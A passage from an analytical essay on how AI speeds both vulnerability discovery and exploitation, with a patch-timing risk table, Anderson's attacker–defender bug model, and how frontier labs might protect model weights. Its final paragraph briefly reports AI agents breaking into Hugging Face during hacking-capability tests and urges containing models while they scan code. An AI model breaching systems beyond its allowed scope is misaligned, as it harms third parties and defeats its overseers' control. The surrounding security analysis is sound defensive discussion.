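AI explains only part of the rise. Organisations that issue catalogue entries have also been clearing backlogs, and many open-source programs are getting serious attention for the first time. FIRST found that the number of flaws that attackers were exploiting, or seemed likely to exploit, had stayed roughly flat. Only about 7 per cent of the 2026 entries were flaws of this kind. The total number of entries is therefore a poor measure of danger, though someone still has to work out which entries belong to that 7 per cent.

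### Thirty days to patch, two days to attack

If an attacker and a software maker find the same flaw, the one who acts first benefits. Releasing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. AI speeds up this comparison, so a fix can put customers who don't install it in more danger than before.

Suppose a software maker releases a fix, attackers have a working exploit two days later, and a company takes 30 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for 28 days. If each of those days carries a 1 per cent chance of a break-in through that flaw (an invented figure), the chance of a break-in over the whole period is about 25 per cent. The table also shows the case where attackers find the flaw first and start using it a week before the fix comes out.

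| When the company installs the fix | Exploit appears 2 days after the fix | Exploit appears 7 days before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | 28 days exposed, 25% risk | 37 days exposed, 31% risk |
| After 7 days | 5 days exposed, 5% risk | 14 days exposed, 13% risk |
| After 1 day | No exposure | 8 days exposed, 8% risk |

If a company takes 30 days to install a fix, its risk falls only from 31 to 25 per cent when the maker finds the flaw before attackers do. Installing the fix within a day would cut the risk from 31 to 8 per cent, even if attackers had found the flaw first. The company needs both improvements to eliminate the risk.

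The example is realistic for many organisations. Verizon's median time to a full fix was 43 days, and Atkinson cites a Mandiant estimate that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch is available. That average covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited.

Faster attacks mainly hurt organisations that already patch quickly. If AI cut the time needed to develop an exploit from two days to two hours, a company that patches after 30 days would be exposed for almost 30 days instead of 28. A company that patches after one day would go from no exposure to 22 hours. This helps explain why the NCSC now tells organisations to patch within hours.

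More fixes don't always mean more work for customers, though. APNIC notes that software makers are putting more fixes into each release without releasing updates more often. Firefox users, for example, received all 271 fixes in one update.

### Whether the flaws will run out

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks defenders will win in the end. He says in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* that defects are "finite" and defenders can "finally find them all". If a program has a fixed number of flaws, each fix leaves fewer for attackers to find, until eventually none remain.

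Ross Anderson's model of Paddy and Brian shows how this could happen, and why the period before it could be dangerous. Paddy, the attacker, finds about one of the program's million bugs in a year, and Brian, the defender, has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If AI makes both of them ten times faster, and Brian fixes every bug as soon as he finds it, Paddy ends the year with about 9 bugs that Brian has missed. At 100 times the speed, he has about 37. At 1,000 times, Brian has found nearly every bug, and Paddy has less than a one in twenty chance of having even one he can use.

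In this model, equal progress therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later. Nobody knows how far real software has moved from the first stage to the second. Mozilla's experience suggests that Firefox hasn't completed that shift, because the stronger AI model found far more bugs than the weaker one had, although Mozilla had also improved its search methods. Mozilla says it hasn't found all the bugs. If Holley is right, better AI models should eventually start to find fewer.

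The model also assumes that nobody adds new bugs, but programmers add code all the time, and AI lets them add it faster. APNIC describes small, single-use programs that AI writes on demand, whose flaws may never appear in a public catalogue. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as programmers submit it. That would work well for a well-run project, but it wouldn't help with old equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes.

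Fixing software also doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that, according to the NCSC, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. AI can write convincing phishing emails cheaply. These objections are stronger than Holley's argument for an ordinary company, which runs other people's software on machines of different ages.

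### A lab that writes its own software

Holley's argument applies much better to the software a frontier lab writes to guard its weights. Atkinson says finding flaws early helps only in code that an organisation controls, monitors and can update before details of the flaw leak. A lab can install a fix in its own code the same day. It also has its newest model before any customer or thief does, so for a few weeks or months it may be able to search its code with a better tool than any attacker has.

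The lab can also keep that code small, as Anderson suggested for the critical part of any system. The "weight enclave" that Thiergart and colleagues propose would suit this approach.

The objections matter more for the rest of the lab. Anthropic couldn't itself repair the suppliers' software that let Cathedral in, and better code wouldn't stop a bribed engineer. AI may therefore make theft through software flaws harder at a careful lab and lead more attackers to target its staff and suppliers.

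If AI helps attackers before it helps defenders, the delay would also hurt a lab more than most companies. An ordinary company can recover from a few bad years, but a lab can't take back weights that someone copies during them. A lab could reduce this risk by having each new model search the code around the weights for vulnerabilities, and fixing those it finds, before anyone else gets the model. The lab would have to contain the model during the search, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.
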